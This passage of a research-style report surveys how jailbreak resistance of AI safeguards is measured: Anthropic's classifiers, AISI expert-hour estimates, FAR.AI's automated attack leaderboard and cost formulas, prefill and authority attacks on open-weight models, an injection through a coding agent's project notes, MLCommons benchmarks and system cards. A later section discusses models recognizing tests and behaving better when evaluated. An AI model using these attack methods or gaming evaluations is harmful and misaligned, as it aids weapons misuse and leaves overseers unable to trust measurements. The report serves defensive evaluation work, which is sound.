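Anthropic also let outsiders test the system, which is the best reply to these objections. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by the two government bodies on several versions of the classifiers, before and after release. Anthropic gave the testers unprotected models for comparison, details of the filter's design and direct access to the classifiers' scores. The testers found several universal jailbreaks, and one led Anthropic to restructure the system instead of just blocking that attack.

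This is good evidence that Anthropic didn't limit testing to people who were likely to fail. The jailbreaks reflect badly on Anthropic's own product, which makes its account of them more credible. But the government testers' successes don't confirm the bounty results. Anthropic doesn't report how long these testers worked or how often they succeeded, and it says it supplied some of the prohibited requests and grading criteria. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours still rests on Anthropic's own program and grading.

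### When the filter isn't running

A classifier's test results apply only if the surrounding software works and the filter is switched on. During the first bounty, one report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the output classifier had correctly flagged the response. A software error then let up to 128 more tokens through to the attacker.

A much larger gap came to light in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the classifiers were inactive on contractor traffic for 11 months. A member of the public couldn't simply have used the same route, but no bounty on the public system would have revealed the problem, however long it ran.

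Anthropic also monitors conversations after they happen, and since June 2026 Claude has helped by assessing its own conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, tested this on Claude Fable 5. Its assessments caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. That rate is 20 times the share of traffic that the 2026 filter refused, and would be too high for automatic blocking. But Claude makes the assessment after it has responded, so a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time and doesn't interrupt the user.

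## Measuring the effort a bypass takes: the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI

Skilled attackers eventually found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's filters, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested. Testing only whether a bypass is possible would therefore give the same result for all these systems, but they differ in how much work a bypass takes. AISI measures this in hours of its experts' time, and FAR.AI estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend.

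How much the effort matters depends on the threat model. A model that takes an expert ten hours to jailbreak may stop someone acting on impulse, but ten hours would hardly delay a group that expects to spend months making a biological weapon.

### Expert hours

AISI's experts look for universal jailbreaks that keep working throughout a multi-step harmful process. In his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) of AISI reported how long the experts took to find some of them.

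| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes (older model) | Over 7 hours (newer model) |
| Two kinds of request to one model | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| The latest models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Seven hours is 42 times as long as ten minutes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, likewise gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart.

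Luck could explain part of a gap like this, because a team may stumble on a jailbreak early or late. Suppose two models are equally hard to break, and that in any given minute the team has the same small chance of success on either. The probability that the second search takes at least *r* times as long as the first is then

$$\frac{1}{1+r}$$

For *r* = 42 this is about 2%, so the newer model was probably harder to break. The comparison between companies is less certain if it comes from one search per model, because even if two models were equally hard to break, one would then appear at least ten times harder than the other about 18% of the time.

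The times also depend on what the experts already know. AISI's team broke the older model with a public attack it had seen before. The ten minutes therefore don't include time spent inventing one. The team has also developed more sophisticated attacks over the years, so newer models face stronger attackers than older ones did. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says AISI is working on better ones.

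He attributes the progress mainly to companies' deliberate investment in defences such as separate classifiers and extra training. In a contest AISI ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The difference between biological and other requests also supports his view, since the same model is equally capable in both cases. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes a similar conclusion from the trends report, that robustness usually depends on "how much company effort and resource" has gone into defences.

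Estimates in expert hours can also become outdated when attackers automate the work. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI introduced in February 2026, took months to develop, but someone who has it can attack the next model with more computation and less expert time.

### FAR.AI's automated search

Other testers don't have AISI's experts, so they can't easily reproduce its measurements of how many hours a bypass takes. FAR.AI's test replaces most of the human search with a program that can run the same attacks on every model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's first edition, which compares Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The tests ran in June and July 2026 through the companies' own APIs, so the results reflect any filters those services used.

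The program builds attacks from 67 techniques. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a story or a document for the model to complete. Another 21 support the request, for example by claiming authority. A further 17 transform the content, for example by encoding it, and the last six are follow-up messages that don't depend on the model's answers. Most of the techniques came from published papers, code collections and online forums. FAR.AI rewrote them instead of copying them, because companies tend to block the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks.

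These techniques can form over 100 million valid combinations. The program drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Each set used the 23 request-carrying techniques about equally often, so the red-teamer couldn't fill the list with variations on one favorite. The red-teamer chose what to combine with them based on what tends to work, without tailoring the choices to any particular model.

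### DeepHarm: requests that are harmful however someone words them

FAR.AI tried each attack on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the 360 requests come from a new collection called DeepHarm.

Many requests on older lists are harmful only because they state a harmful purpose. If someone asks how to get a gun for an attack, deleting the purpose leaves an ordinary question about getting a gun. DeepHarm instead contains requests for technical information that has little legitimate use, whatever reason the person gives.

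FAR.AI's researchers divided each domain into six subjects and wrote a description and two examples for each subject. A jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, then wrote 15 candidate requests per subject and revised them so that they had no innocent interpretation and stated no motive. Three other open-weight models rated the candidates (commercial models often refused to), and people reviewed those on which the three disagreed. The researchers kept six requests per subject, or 180 in total.

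Two outside specialists independently reviewed each of the 180 requests. They judged whether the request made scientific sense, whether it was harmful beyond any ordinary use, and whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing its substance. FAR.AI revised the requests that failed any of these points.

The specialists mostly agreed, but less on chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap more with industrial and educational ones. Timm and colleagues reply that all four models recognized almost every request as harmful. This is fairly weak support, because models also refuse harmless questions on these subjects. FAR.AI also counted a blocked question as a "harmful" label, so a very strict filter would produce a perfect recognition score.

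The other 180 requests, called Propensity, are less technical, and their harmful intent is explicit. Specialists didn't review them. Each domain has 36 requests of each kind, and FAR.AI calls an attack universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of those 72 requests. An attack that worked on every request of one kind would still need to work on at least half of the other kind to count as universal.

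### Three scores that must all pass

A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, gives each response three scores from 0 to 1. The compliance score measures how fully the response helps with the harmful request, and the relevance score measures whether it addresses what the attacker originally wanted. Both must reach 0.75. The rubric score is the share of the expected harmful information that the response contains, and it must reach 0.5.

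A response with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 therefore fails. A high score can't make up for a low one, as it can under StrongREJECT's formula, where a very convincing answer can make up for being vague. The relevance score also guards against counting an attack as successful when it has turned the request into a milder one.

FAR.AI wrote the rubrics much as Anthropic had for its bug bounty, using ten answers that the jailbroken DeepSeek model gave to each request. The rubrics also list harmless information, which earns no credit, so a long but safe answer shouldn't pass. The scores don't measure whether the harmful information is correct, and DeepSeek's mistakes could have ended up in the rubrics.

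Five members of FAR.AI's red team checked the grading by labelling 600 responses. After a second review of the disagreements, the combined scores matched the human labels on 89.0% of responses. The grader flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

These figures may overstate the grader's accuracy. The reviewers re-examined only the 84 responses on which the grader and the first human label disagreed, so the second review could raise the agreement rate from 86.0% but not lower it. The sample also contained roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 28% of the unflagged ones were bypasses. If unflagged responses were more common in the full test than in this sample, the grader probably missed more than 23.6% of all bypasses.

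Such a high miss rate makes the 75% threshold stricter than it sounds. If the reported error rates applied, an attack that really worked on 90% of requests would get a measured rate of only about 69%:

$$0.764\times 0.9+0.023\times 0.1\approx 0.69$$

FAR.AI's counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. For Claude and GPT, the grader's miss rate is unknown, because the final labels for the 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 included no successful attacks. The labellers first marked five GPT-5.5 responses as bypasses, none of which the grader had flagged. The second review, in which nobody could see the earlier verdicts, changed all five to failed attacks.

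### Screening out weak attacks

Running 1,500 attacks on 360 requests against four models would take over two million conversations. FAR.AI reduced this number by testing in stages and dropping attacks that did badly.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Share that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 others | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

Each attack advances separately for each model and domain. For example, one that works against Grok on cyber requests but fails on chemistry advances to the next stage only for cyber.

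The short first stage rarely eliminates a strong attack. An attack with a 75% chance of success per request has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight requests. An attack with a 20% chance per request reaches that threshold only about 6% of the time. The first stage needs 240,000 conversations for all 1,500 attacks and four models, about a ninth of the full total.

### Results for four models

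FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak for a model if it passed the final stage in at least one domain. The average cost is the total spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found.

| Model | Random search (of 1,000) | Expert's choices (of 500) | Average cost in random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
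| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The gap between Grok and Gemini is too large for random sampling to explain. The 95% confidence intervals are about 5% to 8% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini.

The expert's advantage is also larger than the raw counts show, because the expert chose only half as many combinations as the random search. Each of the expert's combinations was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal against Grok, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini. But the expert and the random search did best in nearly the same domains, so random search seems to be a slow but fair way to find a model's weak points.

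Biology was the exception for both weaker models. The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, which fits AISI's finding that companies protect it more heavily. The services for Grok and Gemini blocked most biological requests before the model began to answer, even when no attack was used.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got the same score with apparently different defences. Anthropic's service blocked every plain request in all five domains before the model produced anything. OpenAI's service blocked most biological and cyber requests this way but few in the other domains, so in chemistry the model itself usually had to refuse.

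Timm and colleagues don't report false refusals, so the results don't show how much legitimate chemistry or security work the two leading models refuse.

Among the older models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. In biology, the expert had found ten for Grok 4.3 but found none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had roughly as many as Grok 4.3, or more. The developer, SpaceXAI, had improved the model's biology defences without making it safer overall.

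### How FAR.AI turns a search into a price

The average cost is easy to calculate, but an attacker doesn't need 63 jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what it would cost to find one. They imagine an attacker who takes combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests, and then tests the promising ones thoroughly until one passes. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

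$$\text{cost}=\bar c\times\big[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\big]\times\frac{V}{\sum_v w_v}\times D$$

Here *c̄* is the average price of a response, and *s̄* is the average chance that a combination passes the quick test. The thorough test takes 103 responses, enough to distinguish with reasonable confidence between an attack that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. The expression in square brackets is therefore the average number of responses per combination.

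*V* is the number of combinations in the pool, and *w*ᵥ is the estimated chance that combination *v* passes both tests. Dividing *V* by the sum of these chances gives the number of combinations the attacker should expect to try. *D* corrects for near-duplicates.

Suppose a response costs $0.05 and 10% of combinations pass the quick test. The attacker then uses an average of 17.5 responses per combination, which costs about $0.88. If the pool has 1,000 combinations and their chances add up to 20, the attacker should expect to try 50, which costs about $44. With a *D* of 2, the estimate is about $88.

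### The correction for near-duplicates

Ten working jailbreaks may be ten different ideas or ten versions of one. To tell these cases apart, FAR.AI measures the overlap between each pair of combinations, which is the number of techniques they share divided by the number of different techniques in the two together. Two combinations of three techniques that share two of them have an overlap of 2/4, or 0.5. (Techniques common to every combination don't count.)

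If *n* equally strong jailbreaks all have the same overlap *ρ* with one another, the correction reduces to

$$D=1+(n-1)\rho$$

For ten jailbreaks with nothing in common, *D* is 1 and the estimated cost doesn't change. If their overlap is 0.5, *D* is 5.5. If they are identical, *D* is 10 and the estimate treats them as a single jailbreak.

This correction may not belong in the formula. An attacker who draws combinations at random from a pool of 1,000 is just as likely to hit one of ten similar jailbreaks as one of ten different ones. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block all the similar ones with a single fix. The corrected price therefore combines the cost of finding a jailbreak with how hard the weakness may be to repair.

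The table gives FAR.AI's estimates with the correction.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar estimates. Without the quick test, the estimate for chemical requests to Grok rises from $102 to $719. When Timm and colleagues varied this and other assumptions, Grok was always cheaper to break than Gemini, and the other two models always cost the most.

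The order of the domains is less stable. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, with a cost of $24 to break it. In the table above, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak for Grok. The two sources would therefore lead a reader to different conclusions about which of Grok's defences needs work first.

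The technical results don't support the announcement's description of $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. An attack needed to pass in only one domain to count toward the $58 average, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### What zero successes in 1,000 can rule out

The random search found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but some of the combinations it didn't try might work. If a share *p* of all the combinations are universal, the chance that 1,000 random draws include none of them is

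$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of tries, gives nearly the same answer. The Wilson score method, which FAR.AI used for its published intervals, gives 0.38%. The search is therefore good evidence that fewer than about 0.3% to 0.4% of the combinations are universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI's screening and grading would have recognized.

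But 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so 1,000 tries could all fail even if 300,000 jailbreaks work.

By themselves, the expert's 500 combinations give a weaker limit of about 0.6%, which applies only to combinations this expert would choose. But such combinations were far more likely to work on the weaker models, so their complete failure on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is probably the more impressive result.

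The price formula needs a special rule when a search finds nothing, because the chances in the denominator add up to almost zero and the cost approaches infinity. FAR.AI replaces the sum with 3.0, the same number as in the rule of three, to get a lower bound. It reports the same bound of about $14,200 for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, although the formula uses each model's own price per response. The figure is best treated as a common limit of the test. It doesn't show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally secure, or that Grok is as hard to break in biology as they are.

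Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker must spend at least this much. That overstates the result, because the formula estimates an average. If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would need about 333 tries on average but would have a 26% chance of succeeding within the first 100.

### A minimum standard for safeguards

FAR.AI published the leaderboard along with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack built from the listed techniques lets someone reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including filters on requests and answers, monitoring of the model's private reasoning, and probes that read its internal signals.

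The argument for the standard is that these defences already exist. At least two companies use enough of them to resist all 1,500 attacks, so a developer whose model fails can't blame a lack of known methods. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. It also argues that an attacker refused by one model will try others, so the weakest leading models are a risk even if the rest are secure.

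Failing the test is more informative than passing it. Dozens of universal jailbreaks are strong evidence of poor safeguards, but a developer could pass by training specifically against the 67 techniques. FAR.AI withholds the details of successful attacks from the public and plans to add new attacks, which should slow such training. However, it gives the leading developers an unredacted report so that they can fix the problems.

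### What the price leaves out

FAR.AI's leaderboard uses only static attacks because adaptive ones require searching against each live model, which would have cost too much across so many combinations. Adaptive attacks, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, are the most likely to succeed against well-defended models, and they accounted for most of the harmful answers in the study of three Claude models described earlier. A model with no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test can still give harmful help in individual cases.

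The expert results come from one person. Another red-teamer might have found far fewer than 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok, or found one for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures also don't include the cost of this person's time.

The dollar amounts cover the price of using the models for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They leave out the work of building the toolkit, the list of requests and the grader. They also apply only if the company lets the attacker continue. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, and an ordinary customer who sent even a fraction of that number about mass-casualty weapons might well lose the account. The amounts are therefore underestimates for most attackers. But $58 isn't a minimum, because someone who finds a working jailbreak online may pay almost nothing.

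The test also covers only chat, although people increasingly use models as agents that write and run code. FAR.AI's *Jailbreaking Qoder's Cyber Safeguards* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack on a coding agent called Qoder through the project notes it trusts. The attack adapted to each new request by reusing the earlier success that most resembled it. It succeeded on 27 to 30 of 30 malicious cyber requests, depending on which of four Chinese models ran the agent. Thirty requests is a small sample, but even 27 successes would be very unlikely if the true rate were below about 70%. The researchers first had to jailbreak a few tasks by hand, work that a count of automated attempts would not include.

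### Open-weight models

All the models on the July leaderboard run on their companies' servers. Open-weight models are usually easier to attack, because anyone with a copy can change it or run it without filters. According to the summary of Davies's talk, they are about 15 times easier to attack.

FAR.AI has found that some open-weight models refuse almost all harmful requests when asked plainly but almost none under attack. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine reported in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had refused all their direct requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried three static attacks through DeepSeek's own API.

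| Kind of attack | Attacker's time | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak made for an earlier DeepSeek model | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of authority | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer (prefill) | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The attack that took the least time worked at least as well as the others. It was already public, so the 15 minutes is the time it took to reuse someone else's discovery, as with AISI's ten-minute bypass. DeepSeek had apparently not fixed the weakness when it released the new model. Struppek and colleagues also report that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

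The result was similar for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, when an attack raised its rate from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* reports that this was another prefill attack and that it worked in every domain tested. Once someone has written the text, other attackers can reuse it without searching for their own.

When Moonshot introduced the model in October, it said it had also reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Reducing an ability can help even when refusals fail, because a jailbreak can't make a model do something it is unable to do. But the model remained very capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three simulated networks built to test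 hacking skills.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also refused none of the hacking tasks that AISI gave it as an agent. This suggests that the 0.3% from direct requests is a poor guide to how the model behaves as an agent, though the result isn't a bypass rate, since a model may reasonably help with a simulated exercise. The earlier Kimi K3's safeguards also allowed it to help develop cyberattacks as an agent, according to an evaluation by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, that NIST published.

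Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Moonshot can still add filters to its own service, which would make bypasses there take more effort, but it can't patch or recall copies people have already downloaded.

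## Reporting results: the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark and developers' system cards

AISI measures hours and FAR.AI estimates dollars, so their results don't share a common scale. A company choosing a model would find a standard figure more useful. MLCommons, an industry association best known for tests of computing speed, has tried to create one. Its jailbreak benchmark measures how often a model responds safely, first to plain requests and then under attack, and reports the difference.

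### How version 0.5 works

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark, a draft that MLCommons released in October 2025. The benchmark uses 1,200 requests from AILuminate, MLCommons' existing safety test. These requests cover 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, defamation, and medical or legal advice given without proper safeguards.

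The model being tested first answers the plain requests, and a language model grades whether each response violates AILuminate's rules. A program then applies every attack tactic in the benchmark to every request, and the same grader evaluates the new responses. The grader always receives the original request, so it can check the response against what the attacker wanted even when the prompt disguises it.

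The "resilience gap" is the difference between the two results:

$$\text{gap}=S_{\text{plain}}-S_{\text{attack}}$$

where *S* is the share of responses that don't violate the rules. MLCommons also turns each result into a grade by comparing the model's violation rate with that of a reference model. A "Good" model has between half and one and a half times the reference rate, and a "Poor" one has at least three times that rate.

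| | 39 text models | 5 models given text and an image |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to plain requests | 79.89% | 83.25% |
| Safe responses under attack | 60.07% | 57.98% |
| Average resilience gap | 19.81 points | 25.27 points |
| Models with a lower grade under attack | 35 | 3 |

Six of the text models dropped by two grades, and none did better under attack than on plain requests. But MLCommons tested only open-weight models, without naming them, and skipped any that didn't run easily. The averages therefore describe a convenience sample of open models from 2025 and are weak evidence about today's leading commercial services.

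### Why a small gap can belong to an unsafe model

Suppose that two models have the violation rates below.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations on plain requests | 2% | 30% |
| Violations under attack | 12% | 38% |
| Resilience gap | 10 points | 8 points |
| Net loss as a share of safe responses | 10.2% | 11.4% |

Model B has the smaller gap, but under attack it gives more than three times as many violating responses as Model A. Its gap is smaller partly because it had fewer safe responses to lose; a model that complied with every request would have a gap of zero. The attacks turn 8 of every 70 of Model B's safe responses into violating ones, compared with 10 of every 98 for Model A, so by that measure Model B resists the attacks slightly less well.

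The same thing happened in MLCommons' own results. The violation rate for sexual content rose from 40.7% to 47.1%, the smallest increase of the 12 hazards. The rate for hate rose from 11.1% to 36.8%, the largest increase, yet the models were still safer on hate than on sexual content. Readers can see this because Goel and colleagues report both rates as well as the gap between them; the gap alone would not show it.

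The score under attack is also an average over tactics, each with equal weight. In the 2025 results, two tactics were very effective and another had almost no effect. Suppose that one of 20 tactics works on 95% of requests and the other 19 work on 5%. The average is 9.5%, but an attacker who knows which tactic works will succeed on 95% of requests. Adding weak tactics to the benchmark would make every model look more resistant. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker needs only one success, and they don't present the grade as a risk assessment.

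The grader is a bigger problem. On a labelled set of 921 items, modified with the attack tactics, it missed 17.1% of violations and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe responses. If those error rates applied equally to both halves of the test, the measured gap would be

$$(0.829-0.297)\times\text{true gap}$$

and a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 11. But the error rates can't be the same in both halves. A grader that wrongly flags 29.7% of safe responses should report a violation rate of at least 29.7%, even for a perfectly safe model, and the measured rate on plain requests was only 20.1%.

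The grader must therefore have raised fewer false alarms on the plain requests than on the labelled set. Perhaps the labelled set was unusually hard. Attacks may also make safe responses harder to recognize, in which case some of the 19.81-point gap comes from the grader rather than the models. Goel and colleagues say the grader's accuracy would be unacceptable in a finished benchmark but is good enough to assign rough grades.

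### Sorting the attacks: the February 2026 release

Since the result depends so much on which tactics the benchmark includes, MLCommons next worked on how to choose them. Version 0.7, which Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, describe, is a classification of attacks and a plan for testing, with no scores for models. It sorts attacks by how they change the prompt:

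- Perturbation alters the spelling or wording of a request but keeps its meaning.
- Encoding abuse represents the request in a different form.
- Overt carriers put the request inside an open appeal, such as a role-play or a claim that the rules don't apply.
- Composition and ordering attacks depend on how the parts of a single prompt fit together.

Each family of attacks is divided into narrower categories, and every prompt must belong to exactly one of them, whereas in version 0.5 an attack could belong to several. If one tester files an encoded role-play under role-play and another files it under encoding, they will report different rates for both families even when the responses are identical. A fixed classification also makes it easier to notice when a test consists mostly of well-known role-play prompts.

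The rule is awkward for attacks that combine techniques, as FAR.AI's do. Maple and colleagues classify each prompt by its main mechanism, which means judging which one contributed most. They also exclude multi-turn conversations and attacks that use other languages. Version 0.5 included translation, so a later score based on the new classification wouldn't be directly comparable with the 2025 results.

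Maple and colleagues decided not to publish results because nobody had yet checked the grader's accuracy separately for each kind of attack. That was reasonable given the error rates above.

In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, MLCommons said version 1.0 would come in early 2026, with a more accurate grader, more languages, public rankings and hidden requests that developers can't train on. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) has since reported the difficulty, described earlier, of reproducing older bypass rates.

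### What developers report about their own models

Most developers publish a system card, or model report, with each major model. They choose their own tests, so the percentages for "harmful requests" in two cards may measure different things. The table shows three recent figures for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An outside tester produced the figure for Google's model.

| Figure | What it measures | What it doesn't settle |
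|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, without Fable's added classifiers): 94.67% of responses gave no harmful help through the API, 99.53% on claude.ai | Plain requests in seven languages, without real-time classifiers | How the model holds up under attack, or how the full product does |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra: 91.5% refused | OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks | How many legitimate security requests the model refuses, or how it does on new attacks |
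| Gray Swan, Gemini 4 Neon: 5.7% bypassed | Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons | What happens after many attempts, or what Google's own tests found |

Ranking the three companies by these numbers would be a mistake because Anthropic's is closest to a baseline rate, while the other two involve attacks and cover different subjects.

Anthropic usefully reports a false refusal rate alongside its other figures. It also discloses that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but the value of that statement depends on who searched and for how long.

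A model's name doesn't fully identify what a developer tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. A single biology or cybersecurity bypass rate for "Claude 5.2" would therefore be meaningless.

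OpenAI's new model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same set. The share not refused therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. This large improvement could overstate progress against unfamiliar attacks. If OpenAI built the set from jailbreaks that had worked on its earlier models, the comparison would favor the new one, as in the replayed contest attacks described earlier. The 8.5% also isn't exactly a bypass rate, because a model can fail to refuse and still give an answer that is no use to the attacker.

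OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static and multi-turn jailbreaks. This is good practice, because human attackers have often succeeded over several messages against models that resisted single prompts. OpenAI also uses more cautious settings for accounts it considers high-risk, so an outside tester who sends hundreds of dangerous requests from one account could get more refusals than a new customer would. Testers should therefore report what kind of account they used.

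The closest thing to a direct comparison between Google and the other two companies is older. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the reports on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 against STREAM, a standard for what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological tests. These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025. But those tests measure what a model knows, so even a report that fully met the standard might not show how easily the model's refusals fail.

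### Testing one model with different safeguards

NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a project on comparing biological tests, distinguishes tests of an underlying model from tests of a configured system, its safeguards, and how much AI helps people perform a task. A recent outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why this distinction matters.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, about three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on versions with full production safeguards, versions with the biological classifiers switched off, and versions with no biological safeguards. One test consisted of requests for help evading biosecurity screening.

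The model always refused this task with full safeguards, but an early version rarely refused with the classifiers off, unlike earlier OpenAI models that SecureBio had tested in the same way. Testing only the finished product would not have revealed this weakness in the model's own refusals, and anyone who got past the classifiers would rarely have been refused.

SecureBio reported the problem to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers. This is a good example of outside testing leading to a fix before release, but weaker evidence that the problem is gone, because the perfect score came from the same test that had revealed it. Testing the model on new requests of the same kind would show whether it refuses the whole category.

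### When a model recognizes the test

All of these figures apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way in tests. A model may recognize a test from its artificial setting or unusually blunt requests, and then refuse more often than it would for a real user.

Suppose that a model gives harmful help in 10% of attacks that it takes to be real and 2% of those that it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 60% of test prompts, the team will measure

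$$0.4\times 10\%+0.6\times 2\%=5.2\%$$

which is about half the rate in real use. If the next model behaves in exactly the same way but recognizes 90% of test prompts, the measured rate falls to 2.8%. The developer would report an improvement, although real attackers would succeed as often as before.

A test can also overstate the bypass rate, because a model that treats the prompt as an exercise in which nobody would be hurt may help more readily.

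Developers now treat models' ability to recognize tests as a serious problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of its analysis that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test or its scoring instead of the task) in evaluations and in training. OpenAI also tries to forecast misbehavior with simulations of real use, based on its staff's work with Codex, its coding agent. Such simulations should be harder to recognize as tests than a list of invented requests.

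Both companies raise the issue mainly in connection with models that misbehave on their own initiative, so this is indirect evidence about jailbreaks and doesn't provide a number for correcting a bypass rate. A more direct check would give a model the same harmful requests in an obvious test and in a realistic setting, and compare the rates. Golchin and Wetter came close by rewording HarmBench, removing the blunt language that might reveal a test. Compliance rose steeply, but the experiment can't show whether the original wording had looked like a test or had looked more harmful.

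### GovAI's proposal for a common standard

GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, has proposed that developers make their reports on biological safeguards comparable. Its paper *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations under four principles.

| Principle | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Comparability across companies | Report results on shared tests for each type of biological risk, with false refusals. Report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards. |
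| Attention to how people get access | Report on each major version of the service, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. |
| Safeguards that change over time | State how requirements tighten as a model becomes more helpful for biological misuse, and how new findings lead to a reassessment. |
| Protection of legitimate science | Create trusted-access programs for vetted researchers, with extra oversight if their version has fewer restrictions. |

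The recommendation to report how well a model performs after a bypass is especially useful because jailbreaks weaken some models' answers much more than others', so the same bypass rate can mean different levels of danger. Reporting results for each version of the service would also prevent a company from quoting Fable's results for a customer who has Mythos.

Shared tests are harder to get right. Developers would have a strong incentive to train on them, and a public list would become outdated, as HarmBench did. An independent party would probably have to keep the requests private and replace them regularly, but the summary recommendations leave this arrangement unresolved.

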